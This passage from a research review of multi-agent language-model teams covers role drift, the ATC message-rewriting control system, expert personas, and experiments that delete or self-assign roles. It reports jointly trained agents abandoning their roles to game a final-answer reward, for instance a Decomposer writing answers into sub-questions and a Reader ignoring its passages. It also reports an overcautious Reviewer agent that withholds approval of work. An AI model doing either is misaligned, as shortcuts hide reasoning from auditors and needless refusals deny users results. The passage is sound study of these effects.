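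Imitation is a second explanation. *SPASM* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which one agent's slip becomes part of the other's input and makes the other agent more likely to slip in the same way. A model can also lose track of which messages in the transcript are its own. In *Under the Surface* (2024), conversations where agents swapped roles averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall. Longer conversations have more opportunities for a slip, so this difference alone doesn't show that the risk per message rises with length. But swaps were also rare in the first six messages, and in the negotiations drift typically began after seven or more turns.

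It is hard to tell whether an agent that leaves its role is imitating its partner or returning to its default behaviour. A customer that starts offering hotel packages is copying the seller, but it is also behaving like the helpful assistant that most models are trained to be. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customers drifted more often than sellers, as both explanations would predict. More reasoning didn't reduce drift, which occurred at rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort, but requiring replies in a structured format cut it to 9%. Encouraging disagreement may not help. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Baltaji and colleagues found that instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable.

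The third explanation applies only when developers train the agents of a team together. If the reward depends solely on the final answer, training favours any division of work that gets more answers right, even if it contradicts the role texts. An agent may take over a teammate's work or stop doing its own. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a jointly trained pair in which the reasoning agent often produced blank outputs and left the work to the planning agent, and this led to wrong answers.

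### Scoring a message against its role

Maliha and colleagues built a system called Agent Trajectory Control, or ATC, to catch drift before it spreads. It converts each proposed message into an embedding (a vector) that represents what the message does. Role descriptions and examples of good conduct define a region of this space for each role. ATC then calculates a "role-drift energy":

energy = out-of-role deviation + leakage + 0.5 × speech-act violations + 0.75 × contract breaches.

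The table gives the average of each component in a pilot study, for turns that a separate rubric had classed as drifted or stable.

| Component | What it measures | Weight | Drifted turns | Stable turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-role deviation | Squared length of the part of the vector outside the agent's own role | 1 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Leakage | Squared length of the part inside the other agents' roles | 1 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
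| Speech-act violations | A classifier's total confidence that the message does things the role may not do, such as delegating | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Contract breaches | Number of forbidden acts committed and required acts left out | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

For the drifted turns, the energy is 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 = 1.47. For the stable turns, it is 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.36.

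The average of 0.31 contract breaches in the last row means that at least 69% of the drifted turns had no breach at all, since breaches are whole numbers. This is surprising because Maliha and colleagues define drift as a breach of contract. Either the contracts left out a lot of what the rubric counted as drift, or the software that looks for breaches missed most of them. In practice, most of the score comes from the two vector measures.

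Leakage also depends on how similar the roles are. Suppose the verifier's and planner's roles are each a single direction in the space, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A message that fits the verifier's role perfectly would have no out-of-role deviation, but its leakage would be 0.6² = 0.36, more than three times the average for stable turns. Leakage therefore reflects both drift and the initial overlap between roles.

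Deviation and leakage rose together in the pilot, with a correlation of 0.76. Maliha and colleagues conclude that drifting agents move towards other roles and not just away from their own. That is plausible, but part of the correlation arises because the vectors have a fixed length. The less of a message's vector lies inside its own role, the more of it can lie inside the others.

### Rewriting messages before the team reads them

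ATC acts after an agent has written a message and before its teammates can read it:

1. It scores the message with the formula above.
2. It finds the vector inside the agent's own role that stays closest to the original, with a penalty for leakage into other roles.
3. A language model rewrites the message to fit the role and that target.
4. ATC scores the new version and releases it to the team.

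In one example, an agent responsible only for storing information recommends option B because it is cheaper. In the rewritten message, the agent records that option B has the lowest cost but doesn't recommend it. In another example, a verifier that has begun assigning tasks goes back to checking whether the plan meets the task's constraints.

The full system rewrites every message, including those that already fit the agent's role. Maliha and colleagues describe the last step as a check, but their published procedure has no way to reject a message that still scores badly. They also don't explain how a numerical target guides a rewriting model that takes only text.

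The largest gains came in teams of twelve agents built on at least five model families. The strongest alternative was a fixed workflow, in which agents speak in a set order.

| Test | Role prompts only | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntCollabBench (office workflows) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| MultiAgentBench (varied team tasks) | 53.6 | 61.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.2 |

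On the office workflows, ATC reduced average energy from 0.29 under the fixed workflow to 0.11. This is weak evidence of success, because ATC is designed to reduce energy. The judge's separate ratings are more informative, and in these the share of turns in role rose from 78.2% to 93.5%. But the same judge rated only 65.8% of turns as in role for an agent working alone, which has no teammates' roles to stray into, so it is unclear what these ratings measure.

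The task scores don't have that problem, but it is unclear why they improved. A version that detected drift without rewriting anything still scored 69.7 on the office workflows, 10.5 points above role prompts alone. That gain is hard to explain if the agents received the same messages. The experiments also lack a version that rewrites each message to improve it without reference to roles, so some of the benefit could come from revising the messages at all.

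The reported number of model calls is also odd. ATC used 15.2 calls per task, compared with 12.4 for role prompts alone. If each message takes one call to write and one to rewrite, 15.2 calls are enough for only seven or eight messages. Either the teams needed far fewer messages or the count leaves out some calls.

Rewriting can also remove something useful. In an audit of 100 turns where roles legitimately overlapped, Maliha and colleagues found harmful changes in 5.6% of cases, and in 18.4% when they made the leakage penalty four times as strong. (Percentages like these can't come from a simple count of 100 turns, so they must be averages of some kind.)

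None of the three tests involves question answering. EntCollabBench includes permissions and approvals, so an agent that acts without authority can fail the task for that reason alone. The ice question has no such requirements. If A finds the displaced volume and adds that the level rises by 0.6 millimetres, ATC might delete the statement about the rise. If C then made a mistake, the team would submit a wrong answer even though A had found the right one.

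### When drift raises accuracy

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, found that drift improved question answering. They trained two small teams with a reward only for correct final answers, and both teams got more answers right as their agents abandoned their roles.

In the first team, one agent wrote a search query, a search tool fetched a Wikipedia passage, and a Reader answered a yes-or-no question from the passage. Cao and colleagues tested whether the Reader was using the passage by altering it to imply the opposite answer. For example, one question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that kept to its role should have answered no. During training, the share of altered passages that the Reader followed fell from 86% to 54%, close to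 what it would score by ignoring the passages.

The search tool sometimes fetched the wrong passage, so the Reader's memory was a safer source. The reward did not depend on whether an answer came from memory or from the passage.

In the second team, a Decomposer split a question into simpler ones for a Solver. The Decomposer had the supporting passages but was not supposed to put answers from them into its sub-questions. One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer should have asked where Imperial is and then referred to the result as "#1". Instead, it read the answer in the passages and wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the next two sub-questions. The share of sub-questions containing answers rose from 14% to 60% during training.

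Cao and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty for leaving the role, which they call Role Anchor. For each word fragment the model might write next, they compared its probability under the role text with its probability under a neutral text:

role effect = log p(fragment | role text) − log p(fragment | neutral text).

The penalty grows when these effects differ from those before training. For example, if the role text made "#1" four times as likely relative to "Pecos" before training, it should still do so afterwards. Training can still change the model in ways that affect its behaviour equally under both texts.

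| Measure, near the end of training | No penalty | Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader: follows the altered passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: correct with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer team: correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions containing answers | 59.6% | 14.3% |

Keeping the Reader in its role thus lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Both of its accuracy figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because the role text included an instruction to say when the passages didn't support an answer. Some of the gain from drift may therefore have come from the Reader declining fewer questions.

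Keeping the Decomposer in its role hurt accuracy far more. Training raised the team's accuracy by 31 points without the penalty but by only 5.7 points with it. Cao and colleagues report that the penalty removed 86% of the gain, averaged over three training runs, and they attribute that share to the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

That figure probably overstates the value of the shortcut. In a separate set of runs, medium-strength penalties left more answers in the sub-questions than the strongest penalty did, but accuracy was lower. The penalty must therefore harm learning somewhat. Cao and colleagues had also deliberately paired the Decomposer with a much smaller Solver (0.5 billion parameters against 7 billion), so it is hardly surprising that the team did better when the stronger model did more of the work. Hwang and colleagues saw something similar when a strong web-search agent took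 over most of its team's work.

It is doubtful that a mild penalty helps the Reader. In one set of runs, the Reader answered 41% of questions correctly with a mild penalty and 34% without a penalty, but in the main experiment it reached 44.7% without a penalty.

Cao and colleagues object to drift because it undermines the purpose of the roles. A Reader that answers from memory will be wrong when somebody updates the documents, and the altered passages show how often. A Decomposer that puts answers in its sub-questions leaves less work to share among cheap Solvers running in parallel. It also makes the reasoning harder to audit, because the sub-questions don't show how it reached those answers.

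The first of these losses is serious for a system that has to follow current documents, but the others matter less to someone who wants one correct answer to a fixed question. This partly reconciles the two studies, since keeping to a role helps when the task depends on who does what, as with office approvals, but can reduce accuracy when only the final answer counts. However, the teams in the second study were small, dated Qwen2.5 models, and they drifted because of training. Agents whose underlying models don't change during the work wouldn't learn these shortcuts from it.

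### Do self-written roles hold better?

Every role in these experiments came from people or from the researchers' software, and none of the studies compares drift in self-written roles with drift in assigned ones. Dochkina's study comes closest. Its agents chose new roles for almost every task, but changing roles between tasks isn't drift. Under the Sequential protocol, each agent contributes only once, right after choosing its role, so it has no long conversation in which to drift.

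Agents that choose their own roles could leave them either less or more often than agents with assigned roles. An agent whose role fits the question has less reason to leave it, while a chemist with nothing to do on the ice question may well start on the physics. But agents that can choose their roles may also change them more readily. In MorphAgent, agents rewrite their profiles during the task, so the same change of behaviour could count as drift or as a legitimate revision, depending on whether the agent updated its profile first.

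A fair test would let one team write its own roles and then assign those roles, word for word, to a second team. Both teams would work on the same questions, and a judge who didn't know which team was which would count how often each team's agents left their roles. Any difference would then come from choosing the roles, not from their wording.

ATC would be difficult to use in such a team. It needs a contract for each role and examples of messages that follow it, and a newly invented role has neither. The agents could write both along with the role, but if they misread the question when writing the contract, ATC would enforce their mistake.

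## What happens when role instructions are removed

Keeping agents in their roles is worthwhile only if the roles improve the agents' work. The direct test is to delete the role text, change nothing else and compare the results. Most such tests remove a professional identity, such as "physicist", from a single agent. One study deleted a whole team's roles, including the tasks and decision rights they contained.

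### Expert identities on factual questions

Calling a model an expert does not reliably make its answers more accurate. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no improvement. Basil and colleagues (2025), whom Kassis (2026) cites in *Scientific Agents*, tested six models in *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*. They found no consistent benefit from expert personas on GPQA Diamond or on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

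Kassis's own test used a recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 4,488 questions from nine science tests. The user's message stayed the same, and only the system prompt varied:

- a plain prompt, "You are a helpful assistant";
- one sentence of identity, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician";
- a full profile of the matching profession, typically about 2,500 words on its methods, tools and common mistakes;
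- a full profile of an unrelated profession;
- a general guide to careful scientific work that named no field.

The matching profile scored 0.6 points below the plain prompt (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2) and 0.5 points below the single sentence. The unrelated profile scored 0.3 points higher than the matching one, so choosing the right profession made no visible difference. Kassis belongs to the organisation that publishes the profiles, which would presumably have preferred a better result.

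Two other studies tested open-weight models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared short and long expert personas on MMLU. *One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models in seven roles in turn, including mathematician, skeptic and doctor, and averaged the scores.

| Model | Role text | Test | Change from no role, in points |
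|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One sentence | Nine science tests | about −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Full matching profile | Nine science tests | −0.6 |
| Open-weight models | Shortest persona | MMLU | −3.6 |
| Open-weight models | Long persona | MMLU | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average of seven roles | Five benchmarks | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of seven roles | Five benchmarks | +0.1 |

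Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the chance that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly counted one failing combination out of 36 and answered 35/36, but with a mathematics-expert persona it wrongly counted nine. This is only one problem. The differences with Gemini were tiny, which suggests that the damage may occur only in older or smaller models. The averages from Zeng and colleagues include poor matches, such as a doctor persona for competition mathematics, so they may understate what a well-chosen role can do.

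### Roles written for each question

One study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), did find a benefit. It tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions. Some personas, such as "expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task. For others, a separate model (Gemma-2-27B) named a suitable expert for each question at one of three levels of specificity. For a mathematics question, these might be an expert in mathematics, in real analysis, or in the properties of the ceiling function.

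Question-specific experts at the two narrower levels of speciality gave statistically significant gains over no persona, but broad question-specific experts and fixed experts did not. On average, each step towards a narrower speciality added 0.8 points. Llama-3.1-70B improved on ten of the 27 tasks with the middle level and got worse on none, but Gemma-2-27B got worse on six tasks with the narrowest experts and improved on three.

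This is evidence for writing roles after reading the question, but a narrow label is also a hint, like the profiles in *ExpertPrompting*. For example, "expert in the properties of the ceiling function" indicates which mathematics to use. Some of the models had only two or three billion parameters, so they may simply have benefited from a larger model's interpretation of the question. However, larger models gained more from these labels, which counts against that as the main explanation.

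Irrelevant details in a role can make a model less accurate. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. An agent that invents such details when writing a teammate's role therefore risks lowering the teammate's accuracy for no clear benefit.

Choosing a persona automatically is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that using the best persona for each question, chosen in hindsight, raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for choosing it often did no better than picking one at random. The hindsight figure also overstates the benefit, because a model that answers the same question under many personas may well get it right once by luck.

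### What an identity does change

An identity has a clearer effect on how answers read than on their accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, an old model, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Giving the model a short expert title barely changed its accuracy rating (4.052, compared with 4.054 without a role), but raised its rating for depth of expertise from 3.638 to 3.823 and lowered its clarity rating from 4.896 to 4.716.

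Longer role descriptions, chosen to suit each question, raised the depth score to 3.923 and lowered the clarity score to 4.550. Compared with answers written without a role, the overall score was slightly higher on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.319 against 4.435). The answers were also longer and used more specialist terms, which a model judge may mistake for expertise.

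Long roles also cost more to run. In Kassis's test, the full profiles led to 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens and cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much per answer. The extra tokens mattered on 60 bioinformatics problems where the agent could use tools within a fixed budget. It solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. The harness resent the profile on every turn, and 88 of 180 attempts ran out of tokens or time, compared with 61 of 180 with the plain prompt. In the first of the three runs, attempts that finished within the budget succeeded about 88% of the time with either prompt.

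### Job titles, plans, procedures and tools

A job title does not specify how to do the job. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared job titles with more specific help on five data-science tasks. For each task, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini wrote a program that learned to make predictions from a table of data, and the researchers scored the predictions.

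The agent worked either without a role or as a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. Orogat and colleagues then repeated the test with three kinds of help: a plan the agent wrote for itself, expert instructions on how to do the work, and a tool that described the data. The tool reported details such as each column's type and its number of missing values, but did not prescribe any steps.

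The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, for the four tasks that involved predicting a category. Each range covers the scores for the four job titles.

| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Job title and own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
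| Expert instructions, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert instructions and title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Tool and title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

The role titles had almost no effect. Orogat and colleagues write that self-written plans made the agent's behaviour steadier but not more accurate, though scores under the different titles were already within a point of one another, which left little variation to reduce. Plans also had mixed effects in their tests on school mathematics. Writing a plan first raised Qwen-7B's score from 13.0% to 28.7%, but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 94.6% to 87.6% and Claude Opus 5's from 97.7% to 96.8%.

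Expert instructions helped greatly on three of the four tasks, and most of that gain appeared even without a title. Some of these scores look suspiciously high. A perfect score for predicting Yelp star ratings could mean that a column in the data revealed the rating, or that the program was tested on examples it had learned from. The instructions may still have helped, but probably by less than the table suggests.

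Orogat and colleagues conclude that a capability such as a tool helps only when it constrains the workflow. Their WiFi result contradicts this, because a tool that prescribed no steps raised the score from 37.3 to 62.0. A better reading is that the tool helped when the agent lacked information about the data. It did not help on Yelp or Volkert, where the agent needed a better method, and it made the EU-IT result worse. The differences between titles in the last row are hard to interpret because each version ran only once. None of the tasks was question answering, and a current model might use the right method without the instructions GPT-4o-mini needed.

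### Deleting the roles of a whole team

The tests described so far involved one agent at a time. Yang and colleagues studied a team of three, a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. They deleted the role text but kept the three agents, their speaking order and the limit of six rounds. All three agents received the same instruction: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Each agent was also told its place in the order and asked for its best answer so far and whether the team was ready to submit. The third agent still had the right to submit.

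Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b each attempted 1,600 competition math problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and Llama-3.3-70B attempted 400. Gemma and gpt-oss also attempted 574 college science problems from the SciBench benchmark.

Yang and colleagues used the term "functional collapse" for a first round in which all three agents gave their own final answer. When this happens, the team is three solvers working one after another.

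| Model | Collapse with roles | Collapse without roles | Change in first-answer accuracy without roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.0 points |
| Gpt-oss | 12.0% | 84.6% | +5.0 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.0% | 87.2% | +0.8 points |

The roles divided the work, largely through one prohibition in the Planner's instructions. The Planner gave a final answer in at most 18.3% of first rounds with role instructions and at least 88.9% without them. The Executor answered nearly every time under both prompts, and the Reviewer often restated the answer even when it had role instructions.

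The measure exaggerates the change somewhat, because the role-free prompt explicitly asked every agent for an answer. But the agents' calculations changed too. Without roles, the numbers in the Planner's and Executor's messages overlapped much more, at least for Gemma-4 and Llama-3.3, so the Executor was repeating work the Planner had already done.

This repetition did not make the first submitted answer less accurate. With Gemma-4, the two teams got the same number right, and the small difference with Llama-3.3 could be chance. Accuracy did not fall on SciBench either. The same network plays all three agents, so a Planner that solves the problem itself is as capable as the Executor that was supposed to solve it. With gpt-oss, accuracy rose by a statistically clear margin. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that its answers vary from one derivation to the next and that three attempts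 gave it more chances to find the right one.

### Why the team with roles recovered less often

The teams differed much more after a wrong answer. Whenever the third agent approved a submission, an evaluator with access to the reference solution reported whether it had passed. If it had failed, the evaluator added a hint, and the team could try again in any remaining rounds.

For Gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the team with roles corrected 22.2% of its wrong first answers, and the team without roles corrected 60.9%. Both teams first answered the same 236 problems wrongly. Only the team without roles corrected its answer on 89 of these, and only the team with roles did so on four. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them. The team without roles also corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

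The main reason appears to be that the Reviewer rarely let the team submit. The table covers problems that the team first answered incorrectly. If a team never submitted, the harness graded its final answer once at the end.

| Model and benchmark | Submissions per problem, with roles | Submissions per problem, without roles | Problems on which the team with roles never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
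| Gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| Gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
| Gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| Gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

The Reviewer's instructions forbade approval immediately after a failure, but that rule accounts for only 19% of Gemma-4's refusals on Omni-MATH. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. An agent told to look for faults will probably keep finding them. On the ice question, a less careful team could submit zero, learn that it is wrong and submit 0.6 millimetres while an overcautious C is still checking.

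Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the role text unchanged and having the harness submit an answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 Omni-MATH problems with Gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3% and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. The role-free team had recovered on 54.9% of its failures on the same problems, and a paired comparison found no difference between the two teams' recovery, so the roles themselves had not stopped the agents from correcting their work.

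The role-free team was also not clearly better at using each reply. Across all five settings, on problems that both teams first got wrong, second submissions passed 26.7% of the time with roles and 22.4% without. When Yang and colleagues cut off the role-free team after as many replies as the team with roles had received, the team with roles was ahead by 0.9 points (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3). This comparison is weak because many teams with roles received only one reply, so the matching role-free team could not recover if its first submission failed. For Gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, 141 of the 236 pairs were tied for this reason.

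In some runs, the team found the right answer but got no credit because the harness graded the last answer submitted. Counting the unsubmitted answers widened the advantage for roles in the matched comparison to 2.9 points, with an interval just above zero. The team with roles may therefore have made slightly better use of each reply but lost some of the benefit by not submitting some of its correct answers.

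### How much the recovery result proves

When the evaluator knows the answer, teams benefit from submitting repeatedly, because each submission is another chance to be right and the run ends at a correct answer, before the team can replace it with a wrong one. Someone who asks a team an ordinary question usually can't keep rejecting wrong answers until the right one arrives, so the first submission is often the only one that counts. Removing the roles made little difference to that first submission. A strict Reviewer would also look better if each evaluation cost money or if a wrong submission did harm.

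The hints are a smaller concern. They contained the reference answer word for word in at most 2.3% of failed submissions, though Yang and colleagues did not check whether they gave away part of it.

Both main results on recovery are exploratory. After fixing their original dataset and analysis plan, the researchers added the role-free team that receives feedback. They tried forced submission only once, with one model and one benchmark. They repeated the role-free runs with Gemma-4. Recovery on Omni-MATH was similar at 58.6%, but the advantage on SciBench was no longer statistically significant in the paired test (p = 0.052).

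In the original version of the experiment, deleting the role prompts also deleted the evaluator's reply, because those prompts contained the space for it. Without it, Gemma-4's role-free team recovered from only 5.1% of its failures, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles, and usually repeated the same answer. Adding the reply to the otherwise identical role-free prompt raised recovery to 60.9%. The original comparison would therefore have been misleading evidence that roles help agents fix mistakes.

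### Enforcing roles through message formats

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the roles impossible to ignore. The Planner had to write its plan in a structured format with no field for an answer. The Executor received the problem and this plan, but not the Planner's original message. The Reviewer could accept or criticise the Executor's answer, but could not write its own answer.

This stopped the Planner from submitting answers, but the Planner could still do the Executor's calculations inside the plan. A model judged a sample of first rounds and still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them.

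The Reviewer approved more submissions under the new format, and Llama-3.3's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. Recovery also rose for the other two models, though those gains could be due to chance. But an agent had to rewrite any message that broke the format, and the run ended if the agent used up its attempts. This ended 8.0% of runs with Gemma-4, 9.9% with gpt-oss and 17.0% with Llama-3.3.

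When unfinished runs are counted as wrong, the format changed final accuracy by −2.3, −0.5 and +1.8 points, respectively, and only the loss for Gemma-4 was statistically clear. Excluding those runs gives gains of 1.9, 3.6 and 4.5 points, but this overstates the format's benefit because it ignores the failures that the format caused. Hiding information also caused some of the damage. When the researchers let Gemma-4's Executor see the full history again, accuracy rose by 4.5 points, mostly because fewer runs broke down.

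Stronger models may follow strict formats more reliably. In the planning tests by Orogat and colleagues, Qwen-7B broke the required format on 84.7% of school mathematics questions, while Claude Opus 5 and two GPT-5.6 models never did. Accuracy with those three models still hardly changed, so following the format reliably avoids formatting failures but does not necessarily improve accuracy.

### Which parts of a role have an effect

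Of the four things a role can determine, the right to submit has the clearest effect in a team. It did harm here because the Reviewer used it too cautiously in a setting that rewarded repeated attempts. Task instructions changed which agent did what, but dividing the work did not improve the first answer. Detailed instructions on method seem more useful, at least for a model that would not have chosen the method itself. A tool can help or hurt depending on what the agent lacks.

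Identity is the hardest part of a role instruction to justify. It affects style, but it usually barely changes accuracy or lowers it. The exception is a narrow label written for the question, which may work because it points to the relevant knowledge. An agent writing its own role would therefore do better to include a method, a missing piece of information or a rule for when to submit than a professional biography.

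## Self-assigned and fixed expert roles on question answering

For single agents, only a narrow role label written for the question improved accuracy, and only slightly. Roles could help more in a team, where they also divide up the work. Several research groups have tested teams whose roles came from a model that had read the question or practised on similar ones. They mostly report gains of a few points, but the better-scoring team usually had another advantage besides its roles, such as stored notes, extra attempts or extra training.

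### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes only who wrote the roles. On the ice question, it would compare the developer's physicist, chemist and mathematician with a team that wrote its own roles after reading the question. Both teams would have the same model, number of agents, speaking order and rule for combining answers, and the same total number of model calls, including any used to choose roles.

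A fair comparison also needs well-written fixed roles. A developer who expects science questions can tell every agent to check units and hidden assumptions, so a list of bare job titles is a weak baseline. The agents in the self-assigned team also have to write their own roles, whereas in most existing systems one model writes the roles for every agent.

No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions with agents that propose, criticise and refine their own roles.

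### How large a gap has to be

Many of the reported gains are small enough to be luck. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a selection of 198 questions from GPQA. If a team answers 70% of them correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 points. This is roughly how far the score is likely to be from the one the team would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the difference between two separately tested teams, the standard error is √2 × 3.3, or about 4.6 points. The gap then has to reach about nine points to pass the usual 5% significance test. A team that scores 73% against 70% has answered only six more questions correctly.

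Researchers can detect smaller gaps between the teams if they give both the same questions and compare the answers question by question. Yang and colleagues did this with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one team got right and the other got wrong. Suppose 30 of the 198 questions are like this. If they split 20 to 10, the better team leads by five percentage points, but 30 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. A split of 21 to 9, or a lead of six points, would be significant at the 5% level.

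Most studies of roles publish only total scores, so readers can't do this calculation. Some average scores over several runs, which reduces the effect of chance in a single run but not in the choice of test questions.

### A team that revises its own roles

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) came closest to having agents propose and refine their own roles. Its team for knowledge questions was Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, and it practised on 25 questions from GPQA Diamond. At first the agents had no special roles. They each answered the question, debated for two rounds, and then took the majority answer.

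Gemini, which had the best practice score, then read the transcripts and results and proposed changes to the roles, the order of discussion or the way the team reached its answer. For each question, the team tried up to three new versions in each of six rounds. If a version solved the question, the researchers tested it on five other questions. Finally, they kept up to ten versions that complemented one another.

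One of these versions includes a "final auditor". Gemini found that discussion sometimes made the team lose good reasoning and that "Agent 2" was good at recovering it. It assigned Agent 2 to compare the team's provisional consensus with the first attempts and bring back any well-supported claim the others had overlooked. Agent 2 was Gemini itself, though the transcripts hid the models' names. On the ice question, such an auditor could help if A had mentioned salt water at the start and the others had ignored it.

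This role's description includes no physics or chemistry, and a separate copy of the model screened out any strategy that contained facts from the practice questions. A model wrote the team's roles, but they are fixed by the time of the test and don't change for each new question.

The team averaged 72.8% on three knowledge and logic benchmarks, the best result among the methods in the study. However, the study mainly compares the team with single models and with a perfect choice among their separate answers, rather than with a team with human-written expert roles. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because the team works through every question once under each version before a judge picks an answer. At least one candidate answer was right on 87.9% of questions, so the judge often failed to pick a correct answer that the team had found.

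### Changing only the source of the role

Belov, Kovtun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Factory*, better isolated the effect of the role's source, though with a single agent. GPT-OSS 120B answered every question, and only its profile changed. In one condition, called AutoGen after the agent framework, a model wrote the profile after receiving the question, using the same format as the other profiles. In another, a search program picked the profile closest to the question from a library of about 20,000.

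People chose the library's 40 job roles, such as planner and verifier, and the researchers combined them with 691 subjects from Wikipedia. GPT-OSS 120B then wrote the profiles. The comparison is therefore between roles a model wrote on the spot and roles a model wrote in advance.

| Profile | MMLU (2,070 questions) | BIG-bench (39,185) | BIG-bench Hard (2,437) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 84.7% | 68.5% |
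| Written for the question | 80.9% | 83.4% | 64.9% |
| Picked from the library | 82.3% | 85.6% | 68.5% |

BIG-bench is a large collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, and BIG-bench Hard is a difficult subset of it. On all three tests, scores were lower with a profile written on the spot than with no profile. The gap on BIG-bench is only 1.3 points, but that is about five standard errors because the test has so many questions. Writing the profiles also roughly tripled the number of tokens.

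The library's advantage is less certain. Belov and colleagues report each method's best configuration on each benchmark, which favours methods with more settings to try. They also write that z-tests confirmed the differences in accuracy, but the 1.4-point gap between library and on-the-spot profiles on MMLU is about 1.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.25).

These results seem to conflict with those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found a small benefit from narrow expert labels written for each question. Length may explain the difference, since these profiles also described the agent's traits, functions and tools.

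### Rewriting roles after a failed attempt

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGen*, describe a team whose roles can change while it works on a question. (They are a different group from the one behind Solo Performance Prompting.) The system works as follows:

1. An agent called the Architect reads the question and drafts three roles, each with a name, a description, prompts and a list of tools.
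2. The harness removes drafts with missing fields or forbidden words. It then favours roles whose descriptions differ from stored roles and from one another.
3. A selector picks two roles from the new and stored ones and connects them to a small fixed core of agents.
4. If the team's answer fails a check, the system rewrites the prompt of an agent that isn't helping and may change one of the connections. The team then tries again.
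5. If the answer passes, the system stores the useful new roles for later questions.

The check is much stronger for programs than for ordinary questions, because the system can test a program but doesn't have the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. For those questions, it can only check things like the format and whether repeated answers agree. If every agent mistook the ice question for the freshwater puzzle, their shared answer of zero could pass.

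Wang and colleagues compared MetaGen with single prompts and with fixed-role teams, all on DeepSeek-V3. G-Designer, the strongest fixed-role team on average, learns which agents should read one another's messages.

| System | GSM8K | MMLU | AQuA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 89.3% | 87.1% | 69.7% | 77.6% |
| One model, shown worked examples | 95.8% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
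| Fixed roles, every agent connected | 94.6% | 92.2% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
| Fixed roles, G-Designer | 96.3% | 93.5% | 89.0% | – |
| MetaGen | 96.4% | 93.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% |

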